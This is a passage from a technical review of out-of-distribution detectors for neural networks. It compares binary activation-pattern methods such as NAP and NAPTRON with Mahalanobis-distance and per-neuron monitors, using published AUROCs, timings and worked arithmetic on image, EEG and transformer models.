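| Average of the 16 NAP versions | 81.12% | 78.32% |
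| Worst NAP version | 79.55% | 76.42% |
| NAP versions that beat the Mahalanobis detector | 2 | 7 |

None of the 16 versions beat the Mahalanobis detector on both networks. The two that beat it on VGG-16 took a majority vote among seven or nine layers, but they reached only 77.11% and 77.50% on ResNet-50. On average, the 16 versions did slightly worse than the Mahalanobis detector.

By default, Olber and colleagues recommend using five layers and choosing the pooling that gives a low alarm threshold. They say this setting has the best or second-best accuracy on both networks, but in their own VGG-16 results it scores 79.55% with the sum and 81.09% with the vote, both below the Mahalanobis detector's accuracy.

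A fairer comparison uses the same version of the NAP detector on both networks. The only version with published AUROCs for both adds up the distances from nine layers, chosen by validation accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.030 higher than the Mahalanobis detector's on VGG-16 and 0.007 higher on ResNet-50. Its accuracy was 0.06 percentage points lower on VGG-16 and 0.23 points higher on ResNet-50. This suggests that the NAP detector ranked inputs somewhat better in these trials, at least on VGG-16, but was only about as accurate when classifying them with a threshold.

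Even this version had the advantage of being tuned on each trial's validation images. Olber and colleagues could have removed the selection problem by choosing a version using five of the six training datasets, testing it on the sixth, and repeating this for each dataset.

Olber and colleagues also used an outdated version of the Mahalanobis detector, from 2018. In 2025, Müller and Hein found that rescaling the activation vectors to the same length consistently improved the detector on networks trained on CIFAR and ImageNet data. The NAP detector's lead of 0.01 to 0.03 over the 2018 version is therefore little evidence of how it would compare with the current one.

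### Processing time

The largest difference in the 2023 comparison was in speed. Olber and colleagues measured these average times per image on a computer with a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card:

| Detector | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 2 ms | 7 ms |
| NAP | 8 ms | 15 ms |
| ODIN | 10 ms | 28 ms |
| Mahalanobis | 217 ms | 86 ms |

The NAP detector was 27 times as fast as the Mahalanobis detector on VGG-16 and nearly six times as fast on ResNet-50. An optional step that alters the input before scoring it probably slowed the Mahalanobis detector, since comparing a vector with a set of class means should not take 80 milliseconds on a graphics card.

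This step requires a gradient and a second run of the network. *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses* (2022) estimates that the whole process takes at least three times as long as ordinary classification, because the backward pass that computes the gradient usually takes longer than a forward pass. ODIN alters the input once per image, while the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues alters it once for every monitored layer, because each layer has its own distance and therefore its own gradient.

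ODIN's times allow a rough check. On ResNet-50, ODIN took 21 ms longer than softmax confidence, and the Mahalanobis detector took 79 ms longer. The Mahalanobis detector's extra time therefore equals about four alterations, which is plausible for a detector that monitors a few layers. On VGG-16, ODIN took only 8 ms longer and the Mahalanobis detector 215 ms longer, which equals about 27 alterations. VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights, so something else probably slowed the detector too. The network's two layers of 4,096 neurons may be one cause, since a covariance matrix for 4,096 features has about 16.8 million entries.

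Timings from other studies also point to the altered input:

- *XOOD* (2022) adapted the code of Lee and colleagues and found that the Mahalanobis detector added 1,298% and 1,834% to the inference time in two tests on a ResNet-34, making it 14 and 19 times as slow as softmax confidence.
- *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) measured a total time of 1.18 forward passes on ResNet-50, 1.54 on a DenseNet-121 and 2.12 on a transformer. These times are too short to include a backward pass and a second forward pass.
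- *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured 6.12 ms per image for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance and 5.88 ms for softmax confidence, on a much newer graphics card.

If the ratio of 1.18 also applied to the 2023 comparison, the Mahalanobis detector would have taken about 8 ms on ResNet-50 without altering the input, less than the NAP detector's 15 ms. The alteration may therefore account for the whole gap on this network. This estimate combines measurements from different computers and programs, and Olber and colleagues did not time the detector without the alteration.

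Turning this step off may also reduce accuracy only slightly. In the earlier example of a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, the step raised the AUROC of the multi-layer detector only from 0.984 to 0.991. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that its effect depends on the network and dataset, and that it sometimes does not help. An engineer with a strict time limit could reasonably leave it out, so speed is not a good reason to prefer binary patterns.

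### Binary patterns in object detectors

An object detector, such as the one in a self-driving car, draws boxes around the objects in an image and assigns a class to each. It can therefore find an unfamiliar object in an otherwise ordinary scene and give it a familiar label, a mistake that an image classifier cannot make.

NAPTRON, which Olber and colleagues published in 2023, adapts the NAP detector to object detection by giving each predicted box its own binary pattern. The pattern comes from one layer in the part of the network that classifies the boxes. NAPTRON stores patterns only from training boxes that have the correct class and overlap a real object's box by more than 0.5, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. As in NAP, the score for each box in a new image is the smallest Hamming distance between its pattern and a stored pattern of its predicted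 class.

Some object detectors process every box separately, so each box has its own activations. Others predict several boxes at each position in a grid. For these detectors, NAPTRON uses the activations at a grid position for all of its boxes, so two boxes with the same grid position and class get the same score even if their sizes differ.

Olber and colleagues tested NAPTRON on the object detectors Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and FCOS. In the first test, detectors trained on the 20 classes of the PASCAL VOC dataset processed images from COCO, which has 80 classes. The COCO images contained 20,631 objects from the known classes and 15,704 from the others. In the second test, detectors trained only on the pedestrians, bicycles, cars and traffic signs in BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes, processed images that also contained six other classes. These images contained 152,025 known objects and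 33,920 unknown ones.

An unknown object counted only if the network had drawn a box around it. This makes the results easier to interpret than those of earlier tests, which counted every box in an image without known objects, even boxes that contained only background. However, NAPTRON cannot flag an object that the network did not detect.

The study included ten other methods, although some worked with only one or two of the networks. The table compares NAPTRON with the best of them in each test:

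| Network and test images | NAPTRON, AUROC | Best rival, AUROC | NAPTRON, FPR95 | Best rival, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.779 | 0.822 (VOS) | 56.8% | 65.5% (VOS) |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.699 | 0.725 (VOS) | 76.0% | 78.4% (VOS) |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 0.775 | 0.772 (OpenDet) | 60.6% | 62.0% (OpenDet) |
| RetinaNet, BDD100K | 0.647 | 0.604 (confidence) | 87.4% | 87.9% (confidence) |
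| FCOS, COCO | 0.777 | 0.728 (Gaussian mixture) | 59.8% | 69.9% (Gaussian mixture) |
| FCOS, BDD100K | 0.698 | 0.707 (Gaussian mixture) | 77.9% | 83.0% (Gaussian mixture) |

VOS trains the network with artificial outliers, and OpenDet trains it to group objects of the same class closely together. NAPTRON had the lowest FPR95 in all six tests but the highest AUROC in only three. Even in its best test, a threshold that accepted 95% of the known objects also accepted 57% of the unknown ones.

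Olber and colleagues chose NAPTRON's layer and other settings using Faster R-CNN on the COCO images, so the COCO results may be slightly too favourable. The choice of layer affected the results most, while storing only the most accurate or most confident training boxes barely changed them. For example, with the recommended layer, requiring a confidence of at least 0.9 lowered the AUROC from 0.771 to 0.758.

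The comparison used nearly all the boxes that the networks proposed, including those with a confidence of only 0.01. Engineers usually discard boxes below a confidence of 0.5 to 0.8. Olber and colleagues varied this cut-off and found that the methods' scores changed, but their ranking mostly did not.

None of the ten methods compared with NAPTRON fits Gaussians to hidden activations. The closest is the Gaussian mixture method, which fits several Gaussians per class to the network's raw outputs. NAPTRON had a lower FPR95 than this method in all six tests and a higher AUROC in four. But the Gaussian mixture method also changes how the network is trained and uses a different layer, so its results don't show how a Mahalanobis detector would perform. Another of the ten methods, Gaussian YOLOv3, uses Gaussians to describe uncertainty about a box's position and does not model activations.

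NAPTRON has a practical advantage over the Gaussian mixture method because it leaves the object detector unchanged. The Gaussian mixture method changes how the detector is trained, which made RetinaNet noticeably worse at finding known objects. A per-neuron Gaussian monitor or a Mahalanobis detector would share NAPTRON's advantage.

### The per-neuron monitor in object detectors

In 2022, Hashemi and colleagues extended their per-neuron monitor to PolyYolo, an object detector trained on German street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The monitor evaluates the image as a whole, while NAPTRON evaluates each bounding box.

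The original monitor has separate intervals for each class, but a street scene can contain many classes at once. A pedestrian may affect only a few neurons, and which ones depends on where the pedestrian stands. Hashemi and colleagues therefore dropped the classes and gave each neuron a single interval, calculated from 500 training images. They set the alarm threshold with the conformal calibration described earlier, so that the monitor should flag about 5% of ordinary scenes.

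They monitored the last two hidden layers separately. The last is a leaky ReLU layer, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. The layer before it performs batch normalisation, which rescales the values using averages from training. The table shows how many of 100 images each monitor flagged:

| Test images | Leaky ReLU layer | Batch normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|
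| Ordinary Cityscapes scenes | 3 | 6 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.02 | 7 | 9 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.04 | 91 | 92 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.06 | 100 | 100 |
| Black and white specks, both strengths | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial change, strength 0.02 | 65 | 61 |
| Adversarial change, strength 0.04 | 92 | 89 |
| Adversarial change, strength 0.06 | 100 | 100 |
| KITTI street scenes | 100 | 100 |
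| A2D2 street scenes | 100 | 100 |

The monitor detected strong changes reliably but hardly reacted to the weakest noise. Hashemi and colleagues consider this noise less critical because PolyYolo still found large objects, but they also report that it found far fewer objects overall.

KITTI and A2D2 both contain pictures taken from cars, and the KITTI pictures also come from a German city, so many of the objects belong to familiar classes. The monitor's perfect results on these datasets are probably due to differences in the cameras or image processing. Detecting such differences is useful if any change of camera should raise an alarm, but it is not evidence that the monitor can detect an unfamiliar object.

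A small unfamiliar object would be difficult to detect with a score for the whole image. Suppose 5% of neurons are normally outside their intervals and an animal on the road affects 2% of the neurons. Even if all of those affected neurons left their intervals, the share of neurons outside would rise only to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9%. Ordinary variation between street scenes could easily hide such a change.

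Hashemi and colleagues did not compare their per-neuron monitor with any other detector, and Olber and colleagues did not include that monitor in their test of NAPTRON. The two sets of results cannot be compared indirectly either, because Olber and colleagues tested NAPTRON on detecting individual unfamiliar objects, while Hashemi and colleagues tested their monitor on detecting images that had changed as a whole.

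### Missing experiments

No other research group appears to have repeated the comparison between the NAP and Mahalanobis detectors. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe the NAP detector as state of the art, but they cite the original results and do not test it again.

A replication would need several kinds of OOD input and equal false-alarm rates. When Azeem and colleagues compared many monitors on digits, the ranking changed with the type of input. GradNorm, a detector based on gradients, was best on Gaussian noise and worst on inverted colours. In another of their experiments, the per-neuron Gaussian monitor detected OOD inputs better than the other monitors, partly because it also rejected more ID inputs.

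There also appears to be no experiment that changes only whether the detector uses bits or activation values. The 2023 comparison included several nearest-neighbour methods, but it gives a single result for each method instead of one per network, so these methods evidently did not use the activations of VGG-16 or ResNet-50. Their results therefore cannot show how keeping the activation values would have changed the NAP detector's performance.

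A suitable experiment would run nearest-neighbour searches over the same training images, using the same pooled activations from the same layers. One version would convert the activations to bits and use Hamming distance, and a second would keep the values and use Euclidean distance. Since the NAP detector's bits depend only on the ranking of the channels, a third version should rescale each vector to length 1 to keep only the relative sizes of the activations. Fitting a Mahalanobis detector to the same activations would then separate the effect of using Gaussians from that of using bits.

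## Kinds of input that each detector misses

A detector's average score over many test sets can hide a kind of input that it misses completely. Azeem and colleagues published separate AUROCs for twelve kinds of unfamiliar input, all measured on a fully connected network trained on MNIST. They tested both Gaussian detectors but none based on binary patterns, so there are no equivalent figures for binary-pattern detectors.

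### Whether the low scores are real

On Japanese characters, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.98 and the per-neuron monitor had 0.16. On colour-inverted digits, the Mahalanobis detector had 1.00 and the per-neuron monitor had 0. The 0 probably comes from reading the per-neuron monitor's scores in the wrong direction, as explained earlier, and the other results make this more likely.

On the Japanese characters, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.82, while entropy and the maximum logit both had 0.18. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes. It is usually high when confidence is low, so the two scores should rank images in nearly the same way. The maximum logit, the network's largest raw output, is closely related to the energy score, −log Σ exp(fᵢ), where fᵢ is the raw output for class i, because the largest output dominates the sum. Yet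 for all twelve kinds of input, the AUROCs of energy and maximum logit add up to 0.99 or 1.00. The software evidently ranked the images in reverse order for one score in each pair.

The tuned per-neuron monitor, mentioned earlier, provides a better check. Azeem and colleagues tuned it to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of ordinary digits. Its alarms always mean too few votes, so the direction is not in doubt. The table compares the tuned monitor's alarm rates with the AUROCs:

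| Input | Per-neuron AUROC, published | Per-neuron AUROC, reversed | Flagged by the tuned monitor | Mahalanobis AUROC, GPU | Mahalanobis AUROC, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred digits | 0.53 | 0.47 | 20% | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.48 | 0.52 | 29% | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Changed brightness | 0.46 | 0.54 | 38% | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Black and white specks | 0.45 | 0.55 | 38% | 0.75 | 0.51 |
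| Changed contrast | 0.44 | 0.56 | 43% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Rotated digits | 0.43 | 0.57 | 42% | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Adversarial digits | 0.21 | 0.79 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Japanese characters | 0.16 | 0.84 | 91% | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Clothing | 0.14 | 0.86 | 91% | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| House numbers | 0.06 | 0.94 | 93% | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.06 | 0.94 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Inverted digits | 0.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.12 |

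The tuned monitor flagged 29% of ordinary digits. Its alarm rates rise almost exactly in step with the reversed AUROCs. Blur is the only input with a reversed AUROC below 0.5 and the only one that the tuned monitor flagged clearly less often than ordinary digits. Tuning changed the monitor's settings, so the two experiments did not use identical scores, but a score that flags 91% of Japanese characters and 29% of ordinary digits must have an AUROC of at least 0.91 × 0.71 = 0.65. The monitor's true AUROC on these characters is therefore probably about 0.84, not 0.16.

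A reversed sign does not explain every low AUROC. The energy score had an AUROC of 0.82 on Japanese characters and 0.21 on inverted digits. Changing its sign would raise the second to 0.79 but lower the first to 0.18, so the score does fail to detect inverted digits.

The Mahalanobis results depend on which processor runs the detector, as the last two columns show. When Azeem and colleagues ran the same detector on an ordinary processor (CPU) instead of a graphics processor (GPU), its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.53 on Japanese characters and from 1.00 to 0.12 on inverted digits. The activations on the two processors differed by at most about a millionth, but a standard function for estimating the covariance turned these small differences into very large ones.

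The likely cause is a direction in which the training activations hardly vary, such as one created by neurons that are almost always off. Suppose rounding makes the variance in that direction 10⁻¹² on one processor and 10⁻¹⁰ on the other. A deviation of 0.01 then adds 100 million to the squared distance on the first and one million on the second, and either amount hides the contributions of all other directions. Shrinkage, described earlier, should prevent this by raising the smallest variances. Azeem and colleagues did not test it, so the GPU figures show only what the detector can achieve when the numerical errors happen to be harmless.

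### Noise, blur and changes of light

With its scores reversed, the per-neuron monitor was close to chance on digits with noise, specks, blur, rotation, altered contrast, or altered brightness. Its AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.57. The Mahalanobis detector did somewhat better on most of these six kinds of input on the GPU, but not on the CPU.

The distortions were strong enough to detect, although a slightly noisy digit may produce normal activations. With the same network, GradNorm, the gradient-based detector mentioned earlier, had an AUROC of 0.89 on Gaussian noise and 0.88 on blur. The Gaussian models of the activations therefore missed distortions that another detector could find.

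Noise probably goes undetected because each neuron in the first layer adds up 784 weighted pixels, and independent errors in the pixels partly cancel. If every weight is 0.05 or −0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise changes the pre-activation by about √784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.14. Differences between people's handwriting can easily change it by more. Filters in an early convolutional layer cover only a few pixels, so less of the noise cancels. This fits the earlier finding that such layers are better at detecting corruptions.

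Blur may be harder to detect because it smooths out the quirks of a person's handwriting, which would move the activations closer to the class mean. Both Gaussian detectors give the class mean the highest familiarity score, and both scored blurred digits as more familiar than sharp ones, except in the CPU run of the Mahalanobis detector.

Binary patterns should also be poor at detecting changes in brightness and contrast, because they discard the magnitude of activations. Few measurements exist, and Cheng's race-track test gives no detection rate for darkness.

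### Inverted colours

Inversion turns white digits on black into black digits on white. The shapes are unchanged, yet this is the easiest of the twelve inputs for a correctly read per-neuron monitor. The arithmetic of the first layer suggests why. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, inversion replaces each pixel x with 1 − x. A neuron with the pre-activation z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b then has

z′ = Σ wᵢ(1 − xᵢ) + b = Σ wᵢ + 2b − z

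The new value depends on the sum of all the neuron's weights, including those for pixels near the edge of the image. These pixels are black in nearly every training image. If black is encoded as 0, the formula given earlier gives a gradient of 0 for their weights on those images, so training hardly changes these weights from their random starting values. Inversion turns all these pixels white, which can push many neurons far outside their usual intervals.

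Large activations may also explain why the energy score fails, because they can produce large raw outputs, and the energy score rates inputs with large raw outputs as familiar. A detector that monitors hidden activations has a clear advantage here. Inversion would probably change many bits in a binary pattern too, though a neuron whose weights have a large positive sum could stay on.

### Filtered signals

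The clearest case of a Mahalanobis detector doing worse than chance comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (August 2026), Bomatter and Gouk trained one network to distinguish normal from abnormal recordings in a dataset called TUAB, and another to diagnose dementia and mild cognitive impairment in one called CAUEEG. To test the detectors, they altered the test recordings to mimic mistakes that could happen in a clinic, such as connecting electrodes in the wrong order or applying the wrong filter.

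The table gives AUROCs for the Mahalanobis detector and for the energy score of the same networks:

| Change to the recording | TUAB, Mahalanobis | TUAB, energy | CAUEEG, Mahalanobis | CAUEEG, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltages measured against a different electrode | 0.851 | 0.435 | 0.925 | 0.230 |
| All channels in random order | 0.775 | 0.391 | 0.799 | 0.483 |
| Sampling rate of 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.654 | 0.451 | 0.640 | 0.531 |
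| Frequencies above 15 Hz weakened | 0.541 | 0.536 | 0.519 | 0.564 |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz weakened | 0.285 | 0.684 | 0.153 | 0.792 |

The Mahalanobis detector was the best of the five classifier-based methods on the first two changes. It also did best on changes of sampling rate in TUAB, but ASH, which prunes activations before computing the energy, slightly beat it on the larger changes in CAUEEG. High-pass filtering, which weakens low frequencies, reversed the detector's ranking of normal and changed inputs. Even the mildest filter, at 2 Hz, gave AUROCs of 0.348 and 0.263, and stronger filters lowered them further. These reversals are real, because the same score, used in the same direction, worked well on other changes.

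Bomatter and Gouk offer no explanation. Removing the slow waves, which make up much of an EEG signal, may leave less variation for the network to respond to, so the activations would lie closer to the class means than those of ordinary recordings. Müller and Hein found a related weakness for short activation vectors in image classifiers.

A small shift of this kind would be enough. The TUAB and CAUEEG networks have 64 filters, which should give 64 features after averaging. If these features were independent and Gaussian, the squared distances of ordinary recordings would average 64, with a standard deviation of about 11. Shrinking every deviation from the mean by 5% would lower the average to 58 and give an AUROC of about 0.34, while shrinking them by 10% would lower it to 52 and give about 0.20. The measured values cover almost the same range.

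If this explanation is right, the detector should also flag inputs whose distance is unusually *small*. Bomatter and Gouk tested the same idea on a generative model. The model assigned higher probabilities to TUAB recordings altered by the 15 Hz filter than to ordinary ones, and the AUROC was 0.016. Scoring recordings by how far their log-probability was from its usual value, in either direction, raised the AUROC to 0.975.

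The gain for the Mahalanobis detector would probably be smaller. In the example with 10% shrinkage, a two-sided score would have an AUROC of only about 0.65, because many ordinary recordings also have distances well below the average. The energy score did best where the Mahalanobis detector failed, so another option would be to add an alarm based on it, but this would add false alarms.

### New classes that resemble the training classes

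The Mahalanobis detector can miss near-OOD images because it adds up deviations in many directions that don't help distinguish them from ID images. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined a network trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Like Kamoi and Kobayashi before them, they split the squared distance into contributions from each direction. The OOD images deviated more than ID images only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions added a large amount to every score but didn't help separate the two groups, which deviated about equally in them.

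Ren and colleagues simulated this with 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Only the first feature differs between the two training classes, whose means are −1 and 1, and the OOD points are centred on −3 and 3. An OOD point therefore lies about 2, or eight standard deviations, from the nearest class mean, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. The other 1,023 features add about 1,023 to every point's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45, so the extra 64 is hard to detect. The first feature alone separates the groups almost perfectly, but they measured an AUROC of only 0.831 with the full distance, close to the 0.83 that a normal approximation predicts.

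#### The relative Mahalanobis distance

Their repair compares two explanations of an activation vector h. One is the Gaussian for class c, with mean μ_c and the shared covariance Σ. The other is a background Gaussian fitted to all the training vectors without regard to class, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. Write MD_c and MD₀ for the squared Mahalanobis distances under the two models. Subtracting one log-density from the other gives

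log p(h | c) − log p₀(h) = −½ [MD_c(h) − MD₀(h)] + ½ [log det Σ₀ − log det Σ]

The last bracket is the same for every image and class, so ranking images by the best log-density ratio is the same as ranking them by

relative score(h) = min over c of MD_c(h) − MD₀(h)

Suppose that a feature has a variance of w within each class, that the class means have a variance of b, and that the feature is independent of the others. Its contribution to the relative score is

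(h − μ_c)²/w − (h − μ₀)²/(w + b)

If all classes have the same mean for a feature, b is zero and the two terms cancel. In the simulation, this almost completely removes the effect of the 1,023 irrelevant features. The first feature has w = 0.0625 and b = 1. For an ID point, both terms average 1, so the feature contributes zero on average. For an OOD point, the terms average 65 and 8.5, so it contributes 56.5 on average, and the AUROC rises to 1.00.

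The repair needs no OOD examples and has no settings to tune. The table shows its effect on real data. The DNA test uses bacterial sequences, and its OOD inputs come from unfamiliar bacteria. In the chatbot test, the OOD inputs are requests of unfamiliar types.

| Model and test | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
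| Trained from scratch, CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as OOD | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| Trained from scratch, DNA | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
| Pre-trained language model, chatbot requests | 0.755 | 0.920 | – |
| Same model after fine-tuning, chatbot requests | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.970 |

The relative distance helped in every test without fine-tuning, but on images it only slightly outperformed plain softmax confidence. Fine-tuning on the ID classes removed its advantage on chatbot requests. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already suppressed most of the features that the classes share. On DNA, however, the relative distance still raised the AUROC from 0.559 to 0.720 after fine-tuning.

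A later test supports this limit. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) used a large fine-tuned network on the same CIFAR-100 task and obtained scores of 0.980 with the ordinary distance and 0.971 with the relative one. The two distances also had nearly equal scores on Japanese characters in the GPU results of Azeem and colleagues, at 0.98 and 0.97.

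The relative distance could miss some far-OOD inputs because it cancels directions that all classes share. If an unfamiliar input deviates by ten standard deviations in a direction where all classes have the same mean, the ordinary squared distance grows by 100 but the relative distance does not change. In the same GPU results, the relative distance lowered the AUROC on clothing from 0.97 to 0.90. However, it raised the AUROC on blurred digits from 0.28 to 0.54, as expected if blur mainly shrinks deviations that all classes share. It might help with filtered EEG recordings for the same reason, but Bomatter and Gouk did not try it.

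#### Why near and far inputs need different directions

Kamoi and Kobayashi found nearly all of their detection signal in the low-variance directions, which seems to contradict Ren and colleagues. The results differ because the OOD data differ. Kamoi and Kobayashi used house numbers, which are far-OOD for a CIFAR-10 network, and did not need separate class means. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues found that a single Gaussian for all classes scored only 0.529. The distance along just the 76 highest-variance directions scored 0.797, more than the full distance.

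Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They split activations by how much each part affects the classifier's output rather than by variance. The part with little effect separated far-OOD inputs better than the full activations. On near-OOD inputs, that part could interfere, and methods that modify activations worked better without it, so no single choice of directions seems best for both kinds of input.

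#### Near-OOD inputs and binary patterns

Binary patterns have a related weakness, though the best measurement of it uses the share of positions that were on rather than Hamming distance. In the box-monitor experiment of Yahiaoui and colleagues, described earlier, this share did worst on near-OOD images for the CIFAR-100 network, where its AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.796 for the activation values of the penultimate layer. On far-OOD images, the share did better than the activation values, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.835.

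The two versions used different layers, which may account for part of the gap. Adding layers before the penultimate one slightly reduced near-OOD detection even when the monitor kept information about the size of activations. But the smallest pre-activations did clearly better than the on–off shares from the same convolutional layers, so most of the loss seems to come from keeping only on–off information. This may be because similar classes activate the same features to different degrees. For example, an unfamiliar animal may turn on the channels for fur, ears and legs just as a familiar one does.

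The published averages for the NAP detector combine near and far inputs, so its weaker results on CIFAR-10 do not measure this failure separately. Changing the detector's percentile might recover some differences in activation strength, but it would still discard most of them.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial change can be designed to fool the classifier alone or the detector as well. Azeem and colleagues used adversarial digits designed to fool only the classifier. On these digits, the per-neuron monitor had a reversed AUROC of 0.79 and the Mahalanobis detector 0.82 on the GPU, both below the 0.92 of softmax confidence.

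Binary patterns can miss a change that moves an image across the boundary between two classes. All images with the same complete pattern share one linear formula, but a class boundary can run through the region where that formula applies. Two images on opposite sides of the boundary can then have different labels and identical bits. The 2018 monitor and the class-specific version of the NAP detector offer some protection because they compare the pattern only with those of the *new* label. They still miss the change if a training image of that class had a similar pattern.

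Changes that barely cross a boundary should therefore be the hardest to detect, and *SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) provides evidence of this. Its detector reduces each activation in a late layer to one of a few levels and is trained to distinguish the resulting codes of ordinary images from those of adversarial ones. Adversarial images that left the classifier unsure had more normal codes than those that made it confident in the wrong label, and they got past the detector more often.

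Their repair was to reject uncertain predictions too. They divided the second-highest class probability by the highest and rejected the image if the ratio was too large. For example, probabilities of 60% for a dog and 15% for a cat give a ratio of 0.25. The table shows the percentage of adversarial images that still fooled both the classifier and the detector, over several attacks designed to evade both:

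| Dataset | Detector alone | With the confidence check | Ordinary images rejected by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7–22% | 3–10% | 7% |
| ImageNet | 13–45% | 2–23% | 11% |

Lu and colleagues expected the coarse codes to make their detector, SafetyNet, hard to attack, because a small change to an image usually leaves its code unchanged and so gives an attacker little guidance. But *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) reported a 98% success rate against SafetyNet on handwritten digits.

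In *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Jamil, King and colleagues (2022) looked for individual bits that reveal an adversarial image. They recorded the on-off bits from all 17 ReLU layers they counted in a ResNet-50, about 6.3 million per image, for 50,000 ImageNet photographs and two sets of adversarial versions. No bit separated the groups perfectly. The largest difference between groups in how often a bit was on was about 60 percentage points for one kind of attack and about 40 for the other.

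A majority vote among selected bits was still right about 90% of the time on both sets. But Jamil and colleagues chose the bits using adversarial images made by the same attack, and on validation images for one attack the detector wrongly rejected 14% of ordinary photographs. A plain Hamming distance uses every bit, so it would count millions of uninformative bits as heavily as the useful ones, much as the Mahalanobis distance adds up directions that all classes share. Jamil and colleagues did not test a Hamming-distance detector, so this is an inference.

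Gaussian detectors are also vulnerable to attacks that target their score. Fort altered CIFAR-10 images in this way so that detectors using a CIFAR-100 network would score them as in-distribution. AUROC fell from 0.980 to 0.413 for the Mahalanobis detector, from 0.971 to 0.718 for the relative Mahalanobis detector, and to 0.275 for softmax confidence. Averaging the scores of several networks made such attacks harder but did not stop them.

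## Results on large classifiers and transformers

Olber and colleagues tested the NAP detector on small images and at most 200 classes. Many current classifiers distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and many are transformers, whose neurons usually have no exact off state. Binary patterns are therefore harder to define and take more memory to store. Gaussian detectors handle the larger training set easily, but their accuracy used to vary greatly between large networks.

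### What a bit means without ReLU

Many transformers replace ReLU with GELU, which multiplies a pre-activation z by the probability Φ(z) that a standard Gaussian variable is below z:

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

GELU maps a pre-activation of 2.3 to 2.28, almost the same as ReLU's output. But it maps −0.7 to −0.17 instead of 0, so the engineer has to decide which values count as off.

The simplest way to turn a GELU neuron into a bit is to use the sign of its input, z. GELU never changes that sign, so the bit is the same before and after the function, as it is with ReLU. But a GELU neuron with a bit of 0 still passes a value to the next layer, and training can still adjust its incoming weights. The theorem that Olber and colleagues used to justify binary patterns therefore doesn't hold for GELU. The argument of Yahiaoui and colleagues about Hamming distance doesn't hold either, because GELU is curved,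 so fixing the signs no longer makes the network linear.

An engineer who wants a cut-off below zero should apply it to the pre-activation. As the pre-activation z decreases from zero, GELU falls to about −0.17 near z = −0.75 and then rises back towards zero, so pre-activations of −0.1 and −2 both give an output of about −0.046. With a cut-off of −0.1 on the output, a neuron would be on at z = −0.1, off at −0.7 and on again at −2.

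Some layers have no on–off function. In a standard vision transformer, the feature vector just before the output layer comes from a normalisation step, and its entries can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The NAP detector can still rank these entries, but with p = 90 it assigns 0 to both strongly negative entries and entries near zero. A second bit marking the lowest 10% would distinguish them.

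### Storing a million patterns

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, divides an image into 196 patches and adds one summary vector, giving 197 positions. Each of its 12 blocks has a hidden layer that computes 3,072 values at each position. Storing one bit per value from one of these layers for the whole training set would take about 97 gigabytes. Storing one bit for each neuron's largest value over all positions reduces this to 0.5 gigabytes per layer, or 5.9 for all 12.

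A Mahalanobis detector for the same 3,072 pooled values needs about 50 megabytes, most of it for the covariance matrix.

Search time is less of a problem. If the detector searches only the predicted class, comparing a new pattern with the roughly 1,280 stored ones takes about 61,000 steps on a 64-bit processor. The Mahalanobis detector needs about 12.5 million multiplications. But ImageNet has only about a quarter as many images per class as CIFAR-10, so the patterns of ordinary ImageNet photographs may be further from their nearest stored pattern.

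### How vector length distorts the Mahalanobis distance

The main problem for Gaussian detectors on many large networks was that feature vectors vary too much in length, and the Mahalanobis detector too readily accepts short ones as in-distribution.

Take a class with a mean vector of length 10. Suppose that the shared covariance gives a variance of 9 along the direction of the mean, because lengths vary a lot, and a variance of 1 across it. The table shows three images:

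| Image | Angle from the class mean | Length | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, long vector | 12° | 18 | 20.4 |
| OOD, typical length | 30° | 10 | 25.2 |
| OOD, short vector | 30° | 4 | 8.7 |

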